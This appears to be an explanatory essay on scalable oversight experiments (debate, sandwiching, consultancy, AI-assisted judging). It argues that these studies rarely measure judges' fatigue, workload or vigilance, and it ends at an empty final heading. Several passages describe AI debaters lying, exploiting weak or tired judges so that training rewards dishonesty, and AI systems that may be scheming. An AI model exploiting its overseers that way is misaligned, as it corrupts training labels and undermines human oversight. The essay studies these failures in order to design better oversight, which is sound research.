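# What human factors research has and has not contributed to scalable oversight experiments

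## How oversight experiments work and what human factors research is

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let a weaker judge reliably evaluate the output of a more capable AI system. The judge, who decides whether the AI's answer is right, is usually a person but sometimes a less capable model standing in for one. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people perform in work systems, especially alongside machines, and of how to design those systems for them. Since the 1940s, its researchers have studied people who watch over machines. Most experiments in which people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do date from 2022 or later. Researchers in both fields test how well people handle a machine's output, but they tend to record different things.

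### Why the judge needs testing

Developers shape current AI systems largely with human feedback. People compare or rate a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they rated highly. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that when raters cannot do this, training will produce models that sound truthful but aren't.

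In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described tasks that are progressively harder for a person to supervise. The easiest are those a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, so an AI has to point it out, and its criticism may also be flawed. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two AI systems attack each other's claims until the dispute came down to something a person could judge.

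They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In the analogy, the judge is an efficient algorithm H that takes a question q and returns true or false. On its own, H can settle only questions in the class P, which an efficient algorithm can answer directly. If one AI supplies a supporting argument x, H can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", which make up the class NP. Adding an opponent who picks a reply y changes the form to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". If the number of alternating moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the class is PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. In principle, a judge of limited ability could therefore oversee a far stronger system.

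Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, and it is weakest where it treats the human, H, as an algorithm. Unlike a person, an algorithm gives the same verdict on the same input whether it is the first case of the day or the four-hundredth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes human error in the theory. Its guarantees require two figures for each round, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The second figure cannot be derived from the mathematics, so researchers have to measure it by observing people.

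Oversight experiments matter because debate could amplify either good or bad judgment, according to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Judges who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody exposes it could reach answers beyond their own ability, but judges who favor whatever confirms their views would reward debaters for supplying it. There may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works, and in 2019 nobody knew whether people were above it.

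The same essay lists the requirements for a usable test. The experimenters must know the right answer without the judge knowing it. This is awkward because the method is meant for questions that nobody can answer independently. The wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters have to know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. The permitted length should be too short for a full proof, and nothing incidental, such as slower replies from a liar, should reveal which debater is lying.

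### What happens in a session

Sandwiching is named for the AI's position between ordinary people, whom it outperforms at some task, and experts, who outperform it. Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full design, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a capable but untrustworthy model without help from experts. Cotra's example was people without medical training trying to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts check how well they did.

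In Bowman and colleagues' version, a participant saw a question with four possible answers next to a chat window. The model did not automatically receive the question. The participant could ask it anything, and could reset it to see whether it would repeat a claim. The participant then chose an answer and a confidence level on a five-step scale. One of the two tasks used stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes and could scroll through the text, while the model had all of it in its input. An answer key took the place of the experts. The scores were accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matched the share of answers that were right. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, feedback that the overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

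In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening before Bob's reply would choose Alaska.

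Michael and colleagues turned this into a working protocol. Their debaters, most of them human, had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The judge began by stating how probable each of two answers seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and from there the judge and the two debaters took turns. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted word for word from the story, and the interface highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. On each turn the judge could ask questions, restated the probabilities, and either continued or ended the debate. The judge's score was

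S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1. Moving from 80% to 90% on the correct answer gains 0.17, which is worth three more rounds but not four. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's side.

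Other teams vary the pattern. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, give the judge a finished transcript, three rounds long by default. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, rely on the gap between a strong model and people who are not experts on the topic, without hiding text from anyone. Each participant picks an answer and rates their confidence from 0 to 100, reads one debate, then answers and rates their confidence again. Debaters can use at most 100 words per turn, to keep the human judges' attention.

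Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant has the same access to the story as a debater but can write and quote twice as much, so the judge can get as much material per round as in a debate. The judge is also scored by the same rule. The judge knows that the consultant may be lying, but there is no opponent to expose the lie. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. *Confirmation bias* (2025) counts it among the situations that can induce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

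In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would choose. Roger proposed this baseline in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, reasoning that if an AI is rewarded for being convincing, and the truth is easier to argue for, then even a scheming AI will do best by choosing the truth. A commenter objected that the truth may not be easier to argue for. Someone without expertise might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and with only one adviser would never see the two side by side.

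To the judge, an open consultancy looks much like an ordinary one. In both, the judge sees one adviser's case, accepts or rejects it, and earns credit for being right. They differ in the error rate shown, which is the share of items put before the judge in which the AI is wrong. The model that Kenton and colleagues used chose the wrong answer on 12% of questions with a source text, 16% of questions without one and 29% of questions with images. In an open consultancy, a judge would see a mistaken adviser at those rates, instead of half the time. Another commenter on Roger's post suggested that, in practice, judges may stop paying attention and defer too early once the adviser has become reasonably trustworthy.

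In assisted judging, the judge rates an output with the help of AI-made critiques, evidence or ratings. In the form that Bowman and colleagues describe, a critique model raises points relevant to the rating, and people supervise the critique model by the same means as the model it criticises. The judge reads the output and the critique, then rates the output. Experimenters can compare that rating with a known answer and with the ratings of people who had no critique. The judge has to evaluate the critique as well as the output, since either may be wrong.

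In many of these experiments, the judge is an AI. Kenton and colleagues used language models in place of people to save money and time, and recommended studies with human judges as a next step. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive for training, while machine labels can be brittle. Model judges can be useful for comparing protocols cheaply, but not for learning how a person's performance changes over an afternoon of judging.

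### Where human factors came from

The study of how well people sustain their performance began with military equipment. In 1939 a group under Frederic Bartlett at Cambridge started work on the design of aircraft and armoured vehicles. In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. Their performance had declined after only half an hour on watch, and the air force shortened shifts.

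American B-17 bombers kept crashing on the runway because pilots confused the flap controls with the landing gear controls. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two sat close together and had similar shapes. Making the controls distinguishable by touch virtually ended the confusion, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Paul Fitts and his co-author Jones concluded more broadly that what investigators had called "pilot error" was a gap between how other people assumed the work should go and how pilots actually did it. After the war, human factors research moved into industry. Waterson (2011), in *World War II and other historical influences*, connects the founding of Britain's Ergonomics Research Society with wartime research bodies and the post-war drive for productivity.

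As machines took over more of the work, people's role shifted towards watching them. H. P. Ruffell Smith's simulator study for NASA examined how pilots' workload related to their errors, vigilance and decisions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes a more recent case, network security analysts, who sort through large numbers of automated alerts, most of them false alarms. Their job is fairly close to checking the output of an AI system.

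*A strategy for human factors/ergonomics* (Dul, Bruder and colleagues, 2012) says that the field pursues both performance and well-being, and that each affects the other. In its order of remedies, specialists first change the environment to suit the person, and select or train people only where that is impossible. Oversight researchers have no such settled order. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes trying to find or train "superjudges", though it also considers whether restrictions on debaters could make debates easier to judge. Michael and colleagues included "judge inattentiveness" among their categories of judges' mistakes, whereas Fitts and Jones would have looked for what in the task caused the judge to lose attention.

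Four concepts from this field apply directly to judging. Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to a person's capacity. Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Reliance is the degree to which people act on a machine's output, and it can be too high or too low for the machine's quality.

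### Measuring the outcome and measuring the operator

All four describe the operator, the person doing the work. Accuracy describes the outcome. An invented example shows how the two can come apart.

Suppose a laboratory compares two protocols. Forty people use each one for forty minutes, and both groups judge 80% of cases correctly. Judges under the first protocol are still fresh at the end, but judges under the second have had to keep half a dozen unresolved points in their heads and are exhausted within the hour. The laboratory picks the second protocol because it is cheaper to run, and hires people to judge for six hours a day. If their accuracy drops to 65% after the first hour, their average for the day is 67.5%. Nearly a third of the labels used in training are then wrong, compared with a fifth in the experiment. The laboratory would probably have had some warning if it had asked the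 judges a few questions about effort at the end of the forty minutes.

Training needs only correct labels, and a longer experiment would have exposed the drop in accuracy without asking anyone how they felt, but somebody has to run that experiment. Carro and colleagues had good reason to give each participant a single debate, since judging one debate can affect how a person judges the next, but this design cannot show fatigue from judging many. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 100 questions with the model's help, which could have taken more than eight hours on the story task. Their accuracy hardly changed between the first half and the second, though practice and the revealed answers could have hidden some effects of fatigue. Even when an experiment does find a drop in accuracy, the designer still has to work out whether to shorten the arguments, lay them out differently or give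 the judge a break.

Michael and colleagues penalized their judges for time by deducting 0.05 from their score for each extra round. The deduction was the same whether a round was easy to follow or the judge struggled to work out what an adviser was hiding. In discussions afterwards, the judges agreed that consultancies with human advisers had been considerably harder to judge than debates, but the scoring rule could reflect that difficulty only through the final probability and the number of rounds.

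## Where oversight researchers took their experimental methods from

Michael and colleagues took their scoring rule from forecasting, their stories from a reading-comprehension dataset, and the idea of debate from a proposal rooted in complexity theory. Other oversight researchers have borrowed from crowdsourcing, social psychology and economics, but few seem to have borrowed directly from human factors.

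### Game theory, reading tests and forecasting

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei described debate as a game. They hoped that telling the truth would be the winning strategy once both debaters played as well as possible. In game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. Michael and colleagues wanted their experiment to come as close as was practical to such an equilibrium between human players, so they showed judges the right answer after each debate to help the judges learn from their mistakes.

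Sandwiching came from a 2021 post by Cotra on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. *Confirmation bias* traces the idea back to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's 2019 essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The design leaves the experimenter to decide what to record about the supervisors.

To test either design, researchers needed a judge who knew less than the debaters or the model. Natural language processing already had a dataset with such a gap, QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. A question entered its hard subset if most of the five annotators who had only 45 seconds with the text got it wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got it right. Debate researchers put the judge in the position of the hurried reader and the debaters in the position of the reader with unlimited time. Michael and colleagues narrowed the set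 to questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. For the wrong answer, they used the option that QuALITY's annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Carro and colleagues point out that many studies use QuALITY because it simulates the gap well, even though the reading task is not particularly complex.

Oversight researchers also took their ways of recruiting and paying judges from annotation work. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) hired 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer, a split meant to discourage guessing. Three people judged each question, and catch trials tested whether they were paying attention. Argument writers earned a bonus whenever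 a judge chose their side.

For a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 32 judges for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. They also used the pilot to set a five-minute time limit. Three quarters of the better judges' first verdicts took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of their verdicts with the story in front of them took at most 195 seconds, which adds up to nearly five minutes.

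These methods are sensible ways to get reliable answers from strangers, but they try to secure attention and skill before the main experiment starts, which makes both harder to study. If a task confuses people or wears them out, the weaker judges will probably show it first, and Parrish and colleagues left those judges out.

The scoring rule has a longer history. A weather forecaster who earns credit only for being on the right side of 50% has no reason to distinguish between 60% and 95%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they really believe. Michael and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on such rules by Gneiting and Raftery. Suppose a judge believes that an answer is right with probability q but reports p. Before any deduction for length, the judge's expected score is

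E(p) = q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. A judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.10 by reporting 90%.

Since judges lose points for exaggerating, experimenters have some reason to take the reported probability at face value. They still have to assume that judges know what they believe and care about their average score. Michael and colleagues paid an hourly wage regardless of score, so the incentive was a place on a leaderboard. They added the deduction for each extra round because debaters with unlimited time could eventually reveal the whole story, whereas a real judge has limited time and attention.

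### The call for social scientists

Irving and Askell thought that a background in machine learning was not enough for this kind of work. In their 2019 essay they invited experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists and social psychologists, along with people from neuroscience and law, but did not list human factors. They wanted help designing careful experiments in which people would play every part, including the debaters, so that research could begin before AI systems could argue well.

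Later experimenters did draw on several of these fields. One study in *Confirmation bias* adapts a social psychology exercise in which people consider the opposite of what they believe. In this version, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Carro and colleagues drew on research on when a group's combined judgment beats that of its members (collective intelligence) and on how prior beliefs affect people's reading of new evidence.

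The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since turned the call into a list of projects, which Irving posted on the LessWrong forum in August 2025. AISI's *Cognitive Science* begins with the errors that people can introduce into training through idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning or moral blind spots. AISI treats addressing these errors as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which people's separate choices produce a good result.

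Some of the projects concern ordinary rating. AISI asks whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's ratings or let raters talk to each other first. It asks how long raters should spend on an item, since very easy and very hard choices should both be made quickly. It also asks which questions best expose a strong model's mistakes, and whether people tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it without question.

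Other projects would test debate protocols on people. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, and proposed a form of cross-examination to prevent this. AISI wants the benefit of cross-examination replicated with human participants. It also wants a first human test of prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol meant to handle arguments whose flaws are too well hidden to find. In a third group of projects, people would audit AI systems that may be scheming, often without knowing the code they are reviewing.

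The AISI agenda draws mainly on cognitive science, economics and research on group decisions, and does not mention human factors by name. Its choice of disciplines probably matters because experimenters act on such agendas. Carro and colleagues, who published their results about a year after the agenda appeared, cite it among their reasons for testing panels of judges.

### Who cites human factors research

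Citations give a rough idea of how much oversight research has drawn on human factors research. A small check of the complete reference lists of five papers with human judges looked for work by five authors or pairs of authors: Mica Endsley, known for her research on situation awareness; Sandra Hart, who helped develop the standard workload questionnaire; Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people use automation; Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote a classic paper on the drawbacks of automation; and John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about trust in automation.

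Only one of the five papers cites any of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts with an AI assistant, cites two. It takes its definition of appropriate reliance, trust that matches what a system can do, from Lee and See. It cites Parasuraman and Riley for the point that relying on a system too much or too little makes the team perform worse. It does not cite Endsley, Hart or Bainbridge.

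The other four papers (*Confirmation bias*, the study by Carro and colleagues, and the two by Parrish and colleagues) cite no one on the list. Carro and colleagues cite a Wickens who co-authored a software package for running experiments, not Christopher Wickens, the human factors researcher.

The check covers only five papers and leaves out some of the best-known studies, including those by Michael and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues. It also misses indirect influences. *Confirmation bias* cites reviews of automation bias from medical informatics and a chapter on the subject by Mary Cummings from a book about decisions in aviation. If her name had been on the list, the count would have been two out of five.

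### Another literature on oversight

Other researchers who write about human oversight of AI start from human factors. They are motivated partly by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. The framework separates doing a task from overseeing it. In one example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, while a senior radiologist audits the decisions and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance.

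An overseer in this framework monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, then watches what changes. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the overseer overlooks or misreads it. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

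Gaube and colleagues cite Bainbridge, Endsley and Parasuraman, and mention the difficulty of staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring. They cite no work on debate, sandwiching or scalable oversight in general.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests, and asked them what the work was like. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, how the AI reached its decisions and where they could contribute usefully, and to be able to talk to other overseers. They then made paper mock-ups of an interface that would help.

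Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with a model from organisational psychology, in which good work is stimulating, lets people use their skills, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Their review of earlier research covers automation, explainable AI and work design, but not debate or sandwiching. The workshops show what overseers say they need, but not whether an interface designed around those wishes would help anyone catch more errors.

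Bainbridge observed in 1983 that as a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose the practice and awareness they would need to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and believe that the people overseeing them are losing the same abilities. They propose deliberate pauses in an agent's work, staff rotation, and training to help overseers recognise their own fatigue. Their history of the "human in the loop" mentions aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, but again not debate or sandwiching. Still, they share a central worry with debate researchers, that developers may train future models on poor human judgments.

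The two literatures concern different kinds of people. The senior radiologist could read the scan without the AI, and the workshop participants knew how to grade a test. The judge in a debate cannot do the task alone, and training the judge in the subject until they can would defeat the purpose. This difference may explain why researchers on human oversight have found little use for debate, but it does not explain why debate researchers have neglected work on human oversight, because a judge who lacks expertise can get just as tired as an expert.

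### Reasons for the distance

Researchers in the two fields publish in different places. Carro and colleagues presented their work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and the two-turn debate study appeared at a workshop there. Cotra and Roger posted their proposals on forums. The papers by Parasuraman and Riley and by Lee and See appeared in the journal *Human Factors*, which machine learning researchers may have no reason to read. Still, the concept of automation bias reached *Confirmation bias* partly through medical journals, so separate venues can't be the whole explanation.

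The speed of AI development discourages slow research. *Confirmation bias* came out in July 2025, but its participants judged answers from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. A team that spends two years studying judges risks producing results about a model that hardly anyone uses. Jain and colleagues call the advantage of combining people with AI a "moving target", since raters improve with practice and models improve too. This rapid change is a reason to avoid long studies, but it doesn't justify leaving out a questionnaire that takes a few minutes. Human attention also changes far more slowly than language models, so findings about judges might well stay useful for longer than findings about a particular model.

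Human factors ideas have reached oversight research through human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. The main HCI conference, CHI, is formally the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems. Both papers by Parrish and colleagues cite a 2021 CHI paper by Bansal and colleagues on whether an AI's explanations help people make better decisions. Jain and colleagues, who call oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem", cite it too. This route would explain why oversight researchers have adopted reliance more than any other human factors concept. Most oversight experiments already show someone a piece of AI advice and record a single decision, which is enough to study reliance but not fatigue over a long shift.

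Debate researchers also have a principled reason to ignore judges' fatigue. If they want to know whether truth wins when both sides play as well as possible, a tired judge only adds noise, which a larger sample will average out. This argument does not apply to assisted judging, where the aim is to study the ratings that real people produce. In debate, the argument is weaker if tired judges tend to err in one direction, because a larger sample will not remove that bias.

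Suppose an alert judge sides with the honest debater 80% of the time, and the judge's attention lapses in 40% of debates. If an inattentive judge picks at random, the honest debater wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of debates, so honesty is still the better strategy, but by a smaller margin. If an inattentive judge instead sides with whoever sounds more confident, and the dishonest debater learns to always sound more confident, the honest debater wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of debates, and training would reward lying.

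If fatigue causes errors that a debater can exploit, it changes which strategy wins rather than just adding noise. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and an experiment in which AI debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. To find out whether tired people make such errors, experimenters would have to record how tired the judge was along with each verdict.

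## What the main experiments recorded about their judges

Experimenters who test oversight methods on people always record the judge's verdict, usually the judge's confidence, and often the time taken. They also try to ensure that judges pay attention, mostly by testing them and removing those who fail. They have rarely measured judges' effort or fatigue.

### Six experiments with human judges

The earliest debate experiments had discouraging results. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges had 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words and choose between two answers. They worked under three conditions in turn: with the story alone, with short excerpts a writer had picked for each answer, and with the excerpts plus the writers' arguments. The excerpts helped a little, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments in a two-turn study,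 in case debate needed back-and-forth to be useful. With only mild pressure to abstain when unsure, judges chose correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% when they saw just the story and the excerpts. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Assisted judging looked more promising. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked labelers (contractors who produce and rate text for training) to list every flaw they could find in a short summary. Labelers found about 50% more flaws when they were shown up to eight AI-written critiques of the summary. When another labeler had planted a flaw in the summary, labelers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

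Debate was much more successful in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) than in the earlier studies. The debaters were language models arguing about stories that the human judges could not see, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges in the earlier studies could search the story themselves, so the arguments had less to add, which may explain much of the contrast.

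Two later teams tested whether debate helps people who start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited some people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and others who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge gave an opinion on a factual claim, spent three rounds with one or two AI advisers, and then gave a final opinion. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among judges with mainstream views and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptical judges.

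That difference cannot be attributed to debate alone. Rahman and colleagues chose their 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better and more practised. Their first opinions were only slightly more accurate than those of the full group, but first opinions would not show how well someone handles an argument.

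Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each protocol. They asked about scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and the fastest supercomputers. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it was essentially unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Debate's advantage was 19 percentage points, give or take 17, by a rough calculation from these figures, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is not. The debate group also had more room to improve, since it started below the 50% that guessing would give.

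The six experiments treated their judges as follows.

| Experiment | Judges | Judgments per judge | Error rate shown | Time and length limits | Recruitment and pay | Screening and exclusions | Other records of attention, effort or understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 | Varied; 102 judges did at least 10 in each condition | One of two arguments | 90 seconds with the material, then 30 to answer | 15 cents, plus 40 if right | Entry test; ban for failing catch trials | Catch trials, completion times, survey |
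| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 | Not reported | One of two arguments | 5 minutes per judgment | Bonus of up to 60 cents, penalty of up to 60 | Better half of 32 pilot judges kept | Response times, survey after the pilot |
| Saunders and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported; six labelers per summary | A third of summaries flawed on purpose | No time limit | Hourly wage | Times over an hour left out of the timing results | Time per summary |
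| Khan and colleagues | 21 | About 45 | Half of consultants; one of two debaters | 900 words per transcript | Hired through an annotation platform | 9 of 30 judges dropped after a test phase | Written explanations |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 for consultancy, 51 for debate | 6.6 consultancies, 8.8 debates | 51% of consultants; one of two debaters | Three rounds | About $16 an hour for the screening survey | Incomplete and unusually quick sessions dropped | Session times, written reasons |
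| Carro and colleagues | 507 | One debate or consultancy | About half of consultants; one of two debaters | Three rounds, 100 words per debater's turn | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour | About 180 of 690 people removed | One attention question |

### What accuracy and confidence leave out

Judges' accuracy depends on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how readily they agree. Human factors researchers measure these separately, as sensitivity and response criterion. The criterion is how much evidence a judge needs before calling an answer wrong.

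Rahman and colleagues did not report these two quantities, but their breakdown of the consultancies shows how often judges agreed with the consultant. Judges ended up agreeing in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and 63% of sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judges had some ability to recognise a bad case, but they mostly went along with the consultant.

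If the judges still accepted 84% of correct answers and rejected 37% of wrong ones, but the consultant was wrong 10% of the time instead of half, they would be right in 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 79% of sessions, up from 60%. They would still accept nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the consultant's error rate.

Judges' confidence helps predict whether their verdicts are correct, at least after a debate. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy reached 94%. The same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74% in Carro and colleagues' experiment. In a real oversight system, the uncertain cases could go to a second judge.

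Judges' confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy after a consultancy than after a debate. The average confidence of Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed flat. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Their debate judges scored 0.231 and their consultancy judges 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by always claiming to be 50% sure.

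After debates, judges were underconfident in Khan and colleagues' experiment and overconfident in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Khan's judges had practiced for weeks on stories they had no reason to care about, while Rahman's judges had firm opinions about a pandemic they had lived through. Either the practice or the opinions could explain the different results.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, grouping them in threes after the fact and giving more weight to the more confident members. The accuracy of these groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion was less useful. When people talked a debate over in a chat room, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting could protect an oversight system against one judge's lapse of attention, but not if all three judges lose the thread in the same long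 argument.

### Time and length

During the pilot for the single-turn study, several judges said that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments. Parrish and colleagues tried 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no gain in accuracy. This was a good test of whether lack of time was lowering scores, but it did not measure how rushed the judges felt or whether they could have kept up the pace for an afternoon. NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, includes time pressure as one of its six scales.

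In the main study, the median judgment took 54 seconds when judges had the story and the excerpts, and 57 seconds when they also had the arguments. Each of the two arguments could run to 500 characters, so reading both carefully could take well over half a minute. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or spent less time on the story, but completion times can't show which.

Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told labelers to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. In an early trial, labelers without help spent an average of 6.27 minutes on a summary and found an average of 0.74 flaws. With eight AI critiques, they spent 6.26 minutes and found 1.31. The critiques may have made the work easier, or the labelers may have done more checking in the same six minutes and finished more tired. The difference would matter to an employer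 planning a full day of such work.

There is some evidence that AI critiques made the labelers' work easier. Labelers could adopt a critique with one click, and in the main experiment they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. They could also have been accepting critiques too readily, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the flaws that labelers reported. These writers considered 71% of the flaws valid when labelers had AI help and 73% when they did not, so labelers were evidently still rejecting most of the bad critiques.

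Saunders and colleagues excluded times over an hour from their timing analysis, reasoning that the labeler had probably taken a break or the timer had failed. This improves the average but discards information about breaks, which are one of the few signs of fatigue that a timer can pick up.

Researchers limited length for different reasons. Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words to give judges the same amount of material under each protocol, and because AI judges tend to favor longer arguments. Carro and colleagues limited each debate to 600 words with people's attention in mind, but they tried no other length, so their results cannot show how much the limit helped.

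Human judges can favor longer arguments too. In the single-turn study, every ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, although the correct arguments were no longer than the incorrect ones. Tired or hurried judges might favor longer arguments even more, and debaters trained to win would then learn to pad their arguments. An experimenter could test this with the data such studies already collect, plus a measure of how tired the judge was.

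### Screening for attention

About one in ten tasks in the single-turn study was a catch trial. Where judges had excerpts to read, Parrish and colleagues made these trials by attaching an excerpt or argument from an unrelated question to the wrong answer. The median judge got 88.9% of catch trials right. The researchers removed the 6.2% of workers who fell below 60% after at least five catch trials.

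Catch trials resemble the rare signals in a vigilance test, since the experimenter knows when each one occurs. Parrish and colleagues could have plotted their judges' misses on these trials against time spent working, but they used the trials only to decide which judges could stay in the study.

Other teams screened their judges more heavily. Khan and colleagues cut 30 judges to 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and how good their written explanations were. They deliberately did not select judges for accuracy, because a real overseer would not have the right answers. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 and kept 68, though they cut many of them because they needed firm believers on each side. Carro and colleagues removed people who failed an attention question or finished very quickly, and others at random so that about half the judges would start with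 the right general belief. They give one total for these exclusions, so it is unclear how many people were not paying attention.

A laboratory that hired judges would screen them too, so the accuracy of screened judges may be the right figure for it to use. Screening can remove people who are generally inattentive, but an entry test will not catch a careful judge whose attention fades after an hour. Repeated catch trials might, but only if the experimenter looks at when judges fail them as well as how often.

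### Asking judges about the work

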